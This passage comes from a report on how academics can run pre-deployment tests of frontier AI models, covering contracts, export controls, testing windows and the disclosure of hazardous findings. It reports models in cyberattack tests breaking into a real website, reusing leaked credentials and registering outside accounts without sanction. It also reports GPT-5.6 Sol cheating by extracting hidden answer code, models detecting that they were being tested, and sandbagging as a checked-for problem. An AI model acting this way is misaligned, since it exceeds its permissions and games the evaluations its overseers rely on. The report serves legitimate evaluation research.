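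Universities rely on an exemption called the fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8 of the regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the text as BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It works as follows:

1. The project must be research in science, engineering or mathematics, of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely.
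2. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.
3. They must intend to publish the resulting technology or software, which means being free to do so without restriction.
4. If the project meets these conditions, the technology or software that results is not subject to the regulations, and the group can share it with foreign members without an export licence.

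A confidentiality review is compatible with the exclusion. The sponsor may read a draft solely to check that it doesn't inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. It may also check for patent problems if this delays publication only temporarily. In either case, the researchers remain free to publish their own findings.

Prior approval may end the fundamental research exclusion because it lets the sponsor withhold findings. According to the University of California, research no longer qualifies as fundamental if the sponsor's review includes deciding whether to withhold the results. OpenAI's supplier terms appear to give it that choice. A university would take a legal risk by arguing that the exclusion still applies because OpenAI has in practice confined its review of METR's reports to confidential material and the university's guidance puts most weight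 on the "actual and intended openness" of results. OpenAI would still have the power to refuse approval. OpenAI's review for factual accuracy is a further problem if its corrections are binding, because the regulation permits a sponsor's review "solely" for the purposes it lists.

Results can qualify again once every restriction on them has expired or the sponsor has removed it. If OpenAI approved a paper in June without conditions, the exclusion could cover its contents from then on. The difficulty would be the preceding months, when the group was analysing and discussing results it was not yet free to publish.

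The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology or software that a company releases to researchers for their work. *Frequently Asked Questions about Export Controls at a University*, a guide by the Association of University Export Control Officers, makes the same point about proprietary information from outsiders. A professor with complete freedom to publish might still not be allowed to show a foreign student the developer's confidential training code.

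A group that loses the exclusion may still not need a licence. The university would first have to work out whether the information is controlled and whether the student's nationality matters. A model's score on a general science quiz seems very unlikely to be controlled. Detailed technical answers about a dangerous pathogen, which some safety testers try to obtain, are more likely to be controlled.

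If the student did need a licence, the university would have to obtain one or keep the student away from the material. A developer can avoid the question by sharing controlled information only with a "U.S. person", an option described in a 2013 Stanford memo. This would be simple for the company but awkward for the professor, because Stanford does not let a project's confidentiality arrangements disadvantage other researchers on it. Universities therefore have a practical reason to protect publication rights even when a researcher is willing to give them up. Harvard cites the exclusion as one reason for its limits on delay.

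### The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to particular AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

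The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

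The Commerce Department lifted the controls on these two models on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day.

The suspension lasted 18 days, which is longer than many testing windows. A similar order during a test would force a developer to remove foreign testers or stop the test. The fundamental research exclusion would probably not help, because it protects research results and does not guarantee access to a company's model. Foreign institutions could lose access too, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

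### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canadian universities have similar limits. Under the University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007), a sponsor that wants to protect its intellectual property can normally delay publication for 90 days, and for six months at most. It can delay a graduate thesis only if university regulations permit it. University of Toronto researchers must submit NDAs to the research office, which negotiates and signs all research agreements. The University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* also sets a six-month maximum and protects students' right to defend and publish their theses without delay.

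Britain's research exemption from export controls depends much less on openness than the US exclusion does. *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) exempts technology in the public domain and transfers made "in the course of basic scientific research". Guidance from the University of Cambridge defines such research as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles, phenomena or facts, and not aimed mainly at a specific practical objective. Testing whether a commercial model could help someone make a weapon has a practical objective, so a British academic doing it might fall outside the research exemption even if the contract placed no limits on publication.

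The work would enter the public domain only once it was published. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* warns that sending controlled research overseas for peer review requires a licence, because the work is not yet public. The Cambridge guidance adds that neither exemption applies to controls on weapons of mass destruction. This probably matters little to someone testing a model's grammar, but it could matter a great deal to a chemist with results about nerve agents.

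### Signing as a private consultant

A professor can avoid many of the university's rules by testing a model as a paid consultant. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* allows full-time faculty 13 days of consulting per quarter, or 130 hours for those who work by the hour. Columbia's *Faculty Consulting* allows up to 20 percent of working time. The GPT-4 testers Murgia wrote about spent at most 40 hours each, which would have been well within either limit.

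At Stanford, a professor who consults for a company must give it a standard addendum before signing the consulting contract, and the company must sign the addendum or acknowledge it in writing. The addendum overrides conflicting terms in the contract and prevents the company from restricting the professor's university research or the publication of that research. It does not give the professor a right to publish the results of the consulting work.

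The professor also loses the university's practical and legal support. Stanford provides no insurance or indemnity for consulting, so if a developer sued over a leak, the professor could face the claim alone. The professor may not involve students, postdoctoral researchers or other Stanford staff, and may use university equipment only incidentally. Any resulting publication must state that the contribution was paid consulting and not part of the professor's Stanford duties.

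A professor who uses their own unpublished benchmark in a private test might break the ban on giving a company early or exclusive access to Stanford research results. Yet that benchmark may be why the developer wanted the professor. Publishing the method first, or negotiating a university agreement that covers it, would be safer.

Stanford also tells consultants never to bring export-controlled information onto campus or use it with university property, even incidentally. A professor who discussed export-controlled results with a foreign doctoral student could violate export controls as well as the NDA.

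Private consulting suits an expert who answers a developer's questions for a few days and does not need to publish a paper on the work. It is much less suitable for an independent evaluation, which may require a team, a computing cluster and a publishable dataset. Professors may find it easier to test models for the US government. Stanford treats work for US government agencies as professional service, which does not count toward its consulting limit, if the pay is no more than a modest honorarium.

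### Can an open laboratory keep a model secure?

Developers also need to know that a tester can protect the model and its answers. METR uses a system of codenames, warns staff not to put sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, rehearses awkward questions with new employees, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. A small university team could adopt all of these practices within a few days.

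Other measures would change how a laboratory works. METR checks the backgrounds of people it hires and requires staff to use a dedicated browser profile to reach its systems. It controls which programs can run on its computers and allows only approved devices to access most services. For each evaluation, it makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. University researchers often share offices and code, and may use their own laptops. A department could give a few testers managed computers and a locked room, but someone would have to pay for and maintain them.

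Restricted teams are harder to reconcile with university rules. METR shares even the developer's identity and the evaluation's timing only with the researchers directly involved. Stanford's policy forbids contracts that stop the university from disclosing the outside party's identity or the general subject of the work. If only part of a research group could see the model, the project might also fail Stanford's condition of full participation. Giving the whole group access would solve that problem but increase the risk of a leak.

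Some tests also need protection against the model itself. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of external cyberattack tests. Irregular, the security testing company, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. It also found and used credentials for the site.

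The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. GPT-5.6 Sol then reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute considered these actions unsanctioned, although it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. The evaluation began on 25 July 2026. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

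In response, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. The announcement described plans for stricter practice, not finished requirements. The incidents suggest that a university group should be cautious about hosting such tests, since a specialist company and a government institute both had trouble containing them. A professor's team would need an isolated network and someone able to stop a run at night or over a weekend.

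Some testing doesn't require containing an autonomous agent. A historian checking a model's account of a massacre, or a chemist asking it questions through a secure website, could work on a managed laptop while the model stayed on the developer's servers. They would still have to protect the model's answers.

Some universities already have the staff and facilities for more sensitive work. According to AUECO, institutions that readily accept restricted research use technology control plans, which set out how they will identify, separate and protect controlled information. Accepting this research gives their researchers more projects to choose from, but it costs more and brings greater regulatory risk. Berkeley Lab's *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access* describes a similar trade-off at a US national laboratory. The lab's director can authorise some projects with publication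 restrictions, but these projects lose the fundamental research exclusion and may need continual monitoring. The institutions best equipped to host a confidential test may therefore also be the ones most used to accepting limits on publication.

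## How much research fits into a few days or weeks?

Even with a signed contract and a secure room, a university team may have the model for only a week. That can be enough time to run a test the team already has, but it is rarely enough to design a new one, and it leaves little time to fix a test that fails.

### How long testers have had

Companies don't report testing windows in any standard way. Most figures in the table below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a public list that quotes system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some entries, so the list may contain small errors. It also omits every test whose length nobody disclosed.

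| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
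| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
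| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues also give the figures for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice".

Some of these numbers give the period of access and others the period of work, and a long period can contain little work, as it did for the GPT-4 testers. The table suggests that windows have not been getting longer, since the longest is from August 2025 and none of the 2026 figures exceeds eight days. But a dozen entries from different testers are too few to establish a trend.

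Sometimes outside testers get no time with a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through US review before the institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House has since reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A university team should not count on getting access that even a government institute with an established relationship can lose.

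### What the EU's 20 days cover

These windows are usually compared with a standard of 20 business days (four working weeks), which comes from the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Under the chapter's Appendix 3.4, a company must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. As an example, the appendix suggests that 20 business days or more would suit most of these risks and most testing methods. Appendix 3.5 applies the same standard to independent outside evaluators.

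Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum requirement, but the wording is softer than that. A company could argue that an evaluator who arrives with a finished test needs less time, because the 20 days include designing the test. The example also covers the whole evaluation, not just days of access to the model, so a company might count preparation done before access begins. Three days for an entirely new kind of test would be much harder to defend. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, similarly says only that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

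Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. If a company signs, regulators will presume that following the code means complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

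Under the timetable in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, regulators can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. The Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tests therefore took place before the rules were enforceable.

Even now, a professor can't demand 20 days from a signatory, because the company has to give suitable conditions only to the outside evaluators it chooses for a systemic risk. It could give a specialist firm four weeks and a chemist on an expert panel three days. It may also go without outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

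The United States also has a voluntary testing framework, finalised in August 2026. The White House had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether the framework set a minimum testing window.

### What a short window permits

Charnock and colleagues describe one to three weeks as short. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts and attacks and run public benchmarks, which usually reveals obvious weaknesses and a rough level of capability. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build custom software for the model to work in, or rerun tests that failed, so they may miss a dangerous ability or report one that a faulty test has exaggerated. This analysis is plausible, but it rests on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that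 gave similar teams different amounts of time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes statements from two outside testers who each had very little time. Their tests show what can go right and wrong in such a short period.

The UK AI Security Institute produced useful results in three working days. It found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. The model refused to help with safety research in 26 percent of interactions, compared with 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 percent for Opus 4.5. The institute could work this quickly partly because its testers can reuse simulated scenarios on one model after another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such scenarios, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company.

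Apollo Research received snapshots of the model on 24 and 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and a model that detects testing may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

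The institute's results support Apollo's caution. In its scenarios, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions, far less often than the earlier models did. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, the model chose correctly 80 percent of the time. A prepared team can therefore measure a lot in three days, but it may not be able to find out whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

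Outside testers also have more to check than they used to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks them to look for five problems:

- The model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
- It refuses tasks that it could do.
- It has already seen the answers, or can look them up.
- Some tasks are impossible or have the wrong answer key.
- The model underperforms on purpose.

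OpenAI recommends reviewing samples for these problems every time a test runs. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

Testers also need to measure how much a model's score depends on the resources they give it. In a UK AI Security Institute cyberattack test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens to meet a deadline would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI sensibly wants such results reported as lower bounds, but its guidance sets no minimum time for all this work.

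### Why developers keep windows short

Charnock and colleagues give three reasons for keeping tests short. A short test is easier to fit in before a release date. It takes less time from the employees who supervise outsiders. And a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version the testers started with no longer resembles the one the public gets.

The release date is the least convincing reason for short tests from a safety perspective, because the company sets it. A competitor's launch may make delay expensive, but that is a reason to start outside testing earlier rather than shorten it. Staff time is a more practical problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each test and using standard terms, so the two sides spend less time negotiating.

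Changes to the model make testing difficult, and a longer window alone would make this problem worse. A developer could instead provide an early snapshot for the slow work and the final version for a quick check at the end. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with Opus 4.6, testing an early snapshot and later confirming that its conclusions also appeared to fit the final model.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. If testers can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer repeated runs to get a precise estimate. Extra documents are less helpful, because a team with a week may not have time to read them.

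Outsiders have little power to insist on any of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

### A ten-day calendar

Suppose a university team has ten business days to find out whether an unreleased model helps novices plan laboratory work. The team will ask the model 200 questions and study how people use it. The schedule below is a fairly optimistic illustration.

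| Day | Work during the window | What must be ready before day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect to the model, record its version and check usage limits | Contract, secure computers and working code |
| 2 | Try 20 questions and read every answer | Questions and scoring rules, already tried on public models |
| 3 | Repair faults, then allow no more changes to the test | Someone free to fix code the same day |
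| 4–6 | Run all the questions several times and hold sessions with participants | Computing budget, ethics approval and recruited participants |
| 7 | Read answers for cheating, refusals and broken questions | Trained reviewers |
| 8 | Rerun whatever failed | Spare budget |
| 9 | Analyse the results and write them up | Analysis code and a report template |
| 10 | Check the figures and send the findings to the developer | A colleague who can check them independently |

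Ethics approval is the hardest step to speed up. University committees review research on people before it begins, which often takes weeks. The committee will want to know what participants will see, but the NDA may forbid the team from describing the model. The team could seek approval for a general procedure, try it on a public model, and ask in advance whether switching models would require another review. Participants might also have to sign NDAs.

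Three days of sessions would produce only a small study. If 20 novices used the model, 20 worked without it, and about half of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 31 percentage points. The team could detect a very large effect but could easily miss a smaller one that still mattered.

The university's schedule has one spare day, and a change to the model could easily use it up. OpenAI warned of a possible bug on the seventh weekday of METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A warning on that day of the university's schedule would come just after the main runs had finished, and the team would have to choose between rerunning a fraction of the questions and reporting results it no longer trusted.

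With 20 days, a testing team could repeat the whole test, or spend the first week writing new questions in response to what the model did. In ten days, it can realistically produce a private report. A journal article would still need comparisons with other models and months of review.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some results stay uncertain for reasons that have little to do with how much time testers have. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

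A model's success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent (two out of five) if the testers discard the tasks it cheated on.

METR got these estimates from its real data:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
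|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as either failure or success requires a questionable assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

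METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it did not blame a shortage of time for this. It based its judgement that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An academic could therefore reword the tasks and rerun them to see whether the three estimates move closer together. That is feasible with the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI could do it with the "railfree" version METR also used unless OpenAI granted access again.

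### Why nobody can repeat a test on a withdrawn snapshot

To help others replicate its test, a team can share its questions, code and settings if the contract allows, but it can't share the model, which stays on the developer's servers. Once the developer closes access to a snapshot, even the original testers can't repeat their work. The developer could repeat it if it has kept a copy, but that would not be an independent check.

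Other checks are weaker. A second team can rescore the saved answers, which would expose scoring mistakes but not mistakes in how the first team ran the model. It can also run the same test on the released version. Matching results would make the original finding more believable. If the results differ, the cause could be a mistake by the first team, chance, or a change the developer made to the model, and nobody outside the company can tell which without the snapshot.

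This matters most when a tester reports a dangerous behaviour that the released model doesn't show. A referee would have no way to tell whether the developer fixed the problem, which is the purpose of pre-deployment testing, or whether the problem never existed.

Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access, meaning that outsiders can keep using a model version after the developer replaces it. They think this would also make it harder for developers to publicise only their best runs. A developer could, for instance, keep each tested version available for a year to a second team under the same NDA. It would have to pay to store and run an obsolete model, and protect any version that lacked safeguards. But the second team could independently check findings from a one-week test, which would have been too short to include such a check.

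## Which findings are too dangerous to publish, and who should decide?

Some reliable test results would be dangerous to publish. The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from the "dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information that may do harm or help someone do it. The definition excludes false information, though that can be harmful too.

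Information can create such a risk in several ways. Bostrom calls specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no details, because knowing that something is possible may be enough for a skilled person. Pointing out a dangerous possibility that is already public creates an attention hazard, because it saves an attacker a long search. In a biology test, the model's step-by-step answers could be a data hazard, and the news that it had solved a certain hard problem could be an idea hazard. Even a list of the questions that worry biosecurity experts might help an attacker see where to look.

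### Danger, trade secrets and embarrassment

Bostrom's term "information hazard" is too broad for deciding what a tester may publish. His catalogue of hazards also includes a firm losing intellectual property to a competitor, and the distress or damage to reputation caused when embarrassing facts come out. The label also depends on whose interests are at stake. Bostrom points out that police knowledge of a criminal's whereabouts is an information hazard to the criminal. A developer could therefore truthfully call a bad test result an information hazard and mean only that publishing it would hurt sales. From here on, "hazardous" describes a finding that could help someone injure the public.

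One experiment can produce all three kinds of sensitive material. For example, a tester might find a prompt that gets past an unreleased model's safeguards and makes it answer questions about chemical weapons. The prompt and the answers are hazardous. If the tester also works out how the safeguard software sorts requests, that method may be a trade secret. The safeguard's failure is embarrassing, and it is also what the public most needs to know about.

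OpenAI's published supplier terms treat all of this alike and let the company refuse publication without giving a reason. If the company cites safety, the tester can't show the disputed passage to an outside expert, because the passage is confidential. The company may be sincere, since employees who dread a bad headline may find it easy to believe that the result behind it is dangerous.

Writing about outside testing already mixes security risks with risks to a company's reputation. In one sentence on the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, Charnock and colleagues mention both leaked methods of bypassing safeguards and reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and advocacy groups, warns of a hypothetical company that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". OpenAI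 let METR publish some unflattering findings, and nothing in METR's reports suggests that OpenAI has used safety as a pretext. But outsiders would find such a pretext hard to recognise.

A better contract would require the developer to mark each proposed cut as either a hazard or a trade secret, and would give the developer no power over anything else. The two need different rules because a trade secret can reasonably lose its protection on a fixed date, while a method for making a poison works just as well two years later.

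### Releasing a finding in parts

A tester can often publish most of a study and hold back a small part. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out four levels of disclosure for this purpose:

- **L0, public.** The researchers release their code, the evaluation software, the overall results, a summary of the uncertainties and whatever data the law allows.
- **L1, public with redactions.** They publish the material but black out prompts, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or attack details that would give someone a dangerous capability. They also record why.
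- **L2, controlled access.** They share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who may repeat the work or attack it but must follow agreed rules on disclosure.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

Whatever the level, researchers who withhold something must list it, justify the decision, explain how a suitable person could get access, and state when they will review the decision. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

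The levels in Navaie's "disclosure ladder" are less like a ladder than the name suggests. L1 and L2 govern who sees the material and L3 governs when, so a set of transcripts could be at L2 this year and become public later. There is also no level for material that should never be released, which probably includes some biology. Navaie intends the same levels to protect both commercial secrets and dangerous information, so readers of a paper marked "L2" can't tell which is being withheld unless the written justification specifies it.

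Navaie's levels cover a whole research project. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a more detailed guide to the contents of a published report. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its first version has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion that applies.

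To score well, authors must say what danger the test is about and what result would have worried them. They must give the number of questions, explain the scoring, identify the model version and say which safeguards were on. They must also give a margin of error and the number of runs. If human experts took the same test, the report must state how many there were, their qualifications, how the authors recruited them, how long they had and how they scored. Authors must also say how long the developer's staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

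STREAM requires at least one sample question with an answer, but authors may black out major parts of both. In an invented sample, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the genetic change and about 1,000 words of procedure. They leave the question's structure visible, mark the length of the longer cuts and say the question was of roughly average difficulty. A biologist could learn quite a lot from this about how demanding the test was, but very little about how to carry out the procedure.

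Authors may leave out other sensitive details, such as ways of defeating safeguards. They lose no points for this if the report confirms that an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, has seen the missing details and that body supplies a statement about them. Details to omit include how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

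This arrangement is practical because several developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM. But McCaslin and colleagues also did not want to make companies reveal "proprietary methods" or anything else inappropriate to share, so STREAM, too, mixes safety and commercial reasons for withholding details. The independent statement reduces this problem, because someone outside the company has at least seen what is missing.

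A high STREAM score shows that a report is informative, but the test may still be poor and the model may still be dangerous. The first version of STREAM does not fully cover studies of how much a model helps novices, or open-ended probing by experts, which is the kind of testing academics most often do.

### Sorting the results of a biology test

Suppose a university team gives an unreleased model 200 questions about mistakes in laboratory work. The model answers 58 percent correctly, and twelve microbiologists average 45 percent on the same test. The table shows one reasonable way to sort the results using Navaie's levels.

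| Material | Level | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | L0 | 58 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points |
| Sample size | L0 | 200 questions, and the number of times the team ran them |
| Expert baseline | L0 | The 12 experts' average score, qualifications and time allowed, without their names |
| Test questions | L1 for one example, L2 for the rest | A redacted question and answer, with a note on whether it is typical |
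| Transcripts | L2, with some moving to L3 | Counts of refusals and errors, and a description of what the team withheld |

Disclosing that the test had 200 questions wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and readers need that number to judge how reliable the result is. With only 20 questions, the margin of error would have been about 22 points, and the model might have been no better than the microbiologists. The human baseline is equally harmless and necessary, because the model's score of 58 percent means little until readers know that trained people score 45. A developer that withheld either figure on safety grounds would need to explain why.

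The headline score is slightly harder to judge because it could be an idea hazard, since a would-be attacker could learn from it that the model is worth consulting. But people will test the model themselves once it is public, and if the score came from a version that the developer never releases, an attacker can't use that version. The team should probably delay publishing the score only if it reveals a gap in the safeguards that people can already exploit. Even then, the team could announce that a result exists.

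There are two reasons to restrict the full set of questions. Together, the questions might amount to a guide to the difficult steps in dangerous work. If published, they would also be useless for testing later models that had learned the answers from the internet. The second reason is a good one, but it isn't about safety, so the team should say which reason applies to which questions.

Transcripts need the most care because they contain the model's actual answers. The team could let a few vetted biologists read them all, including a journal's referees if the journal agrees. If a transcript is dangerous only because it shows how to get around a safeguard, the team could publish it after the developer fixes the safeguard. A transcript that contains a working procedure for something harmful should stay restricted, because the procedure will still work however the developer changes the model.

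STREAM would lead to much the same public report. It requires the score, the sample size, an example question and details of the baseline, but not the remaining questions or the transcripts. A reader could use that report to judge whether the team's conclusion followed from its numbers. The vetted biologists would need to judge whether the questions measured anything that matters to a real attacker.

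### Does secrecy stop an attacker?

One argument for withholding findings is that publication is irreversible. A team that wrongly withholds a transcript for a year costs other researchers a year, but it can still release the transcript, whereas it cannot recall copies of one it wrongly published. Imperfect withholding can also be worthwhile. Partnership on AI argues that restricted release makes misuse harder and less convenient, which reduces the number of people able to attempt it and gives others time to prepare.

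Computer security researchers have long dealt with this argument and are mostly suspicious of it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the field's view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system. Relying on concealment can give designers a false sense of security. An attacker may also find a flaw that nobody has published. If researchers publish it, the owner has a reason to fix it and other designers learn what to avoid.

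Attempts at secrecy can even attract attackers. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

These objections apply best to weaknesses in a model's safeguards, because the developer can repair them and outsiders who know about them can check the repair. They apply much less well to biology. No repair as quick as a software update can protect people from a pathogen, so publishing a method could help attackers long before it helped anyone build a defence. Partnership on AI noticed a similar difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no software company to notify.

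Hall and colleagues accept that openness isn't always best, since hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They report that security researchers generally prefer graded disclosure to publishing everything at once, and they cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it. AI safety research often seems to lack that scrutiny. In a small pilot, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that publishing a transcript would not guarantee that anyone checked it.

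The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different parts of a study. The case for secrecy is strong for procedures and unrepaired weaknesses, but weak for scores, sample sizes and the fact that a safeguard failed, because these help an attacker very little and a safety claim is hard to judge without them. Before withholding anything, a tester should also ask how soon someone else would find it. If any customer could get the same answer from the released model, hiding the transcript would protect almost nobody, and the developer should be fixing the model.

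### An earlier attempt at publication norms

AI researchers were arguing about dangerous publications before outside testing became common. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was concerned about misuse. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader effects of their work. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations.

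Under one set of recommendations, researchers should discuss possible harms openly and report more in their papers, including what the work was for, what it might lead to and how much computing power it used. Laboratory leaders should review the risks early, while the project is still easy to change, and praise people who point out problems. Conferences and journals should judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that might be too risky to publish.

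The separate review is the most useful of these for testers. Ordinary referees judge whether work is sound and new, which requires different expertise from judging whether it is dangerous. Partnership on AI also warned against rejecting papers merely because of the risks their authors listed, since authors would soon list fewer. Reviewers should instead look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example with redactions or with code available only to vetted people.

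The recommendations assume that authors and journals control what is published, but an academic tester may need the developer's approval before a journal sees anything. Partnership on AI recognised that it is difficult to tell real concern about harm from protection of valuable technology, and suggested that authors might disclose any edits a company had made to a paper. That would suit pre-deployment testing well. A short note such as "the developer removed two passages as hazardous and one as a trade secret" would reveal nothing dangerous and would help readers judge how far to trust the rest. Partnership on AI did not settle how to enforce such a rule.

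### Who should decide?

The tester, the developer, a university committee or a government body could each decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. All of them could contribute to the decision, but none is obviously fit to make it alone.

| Decider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
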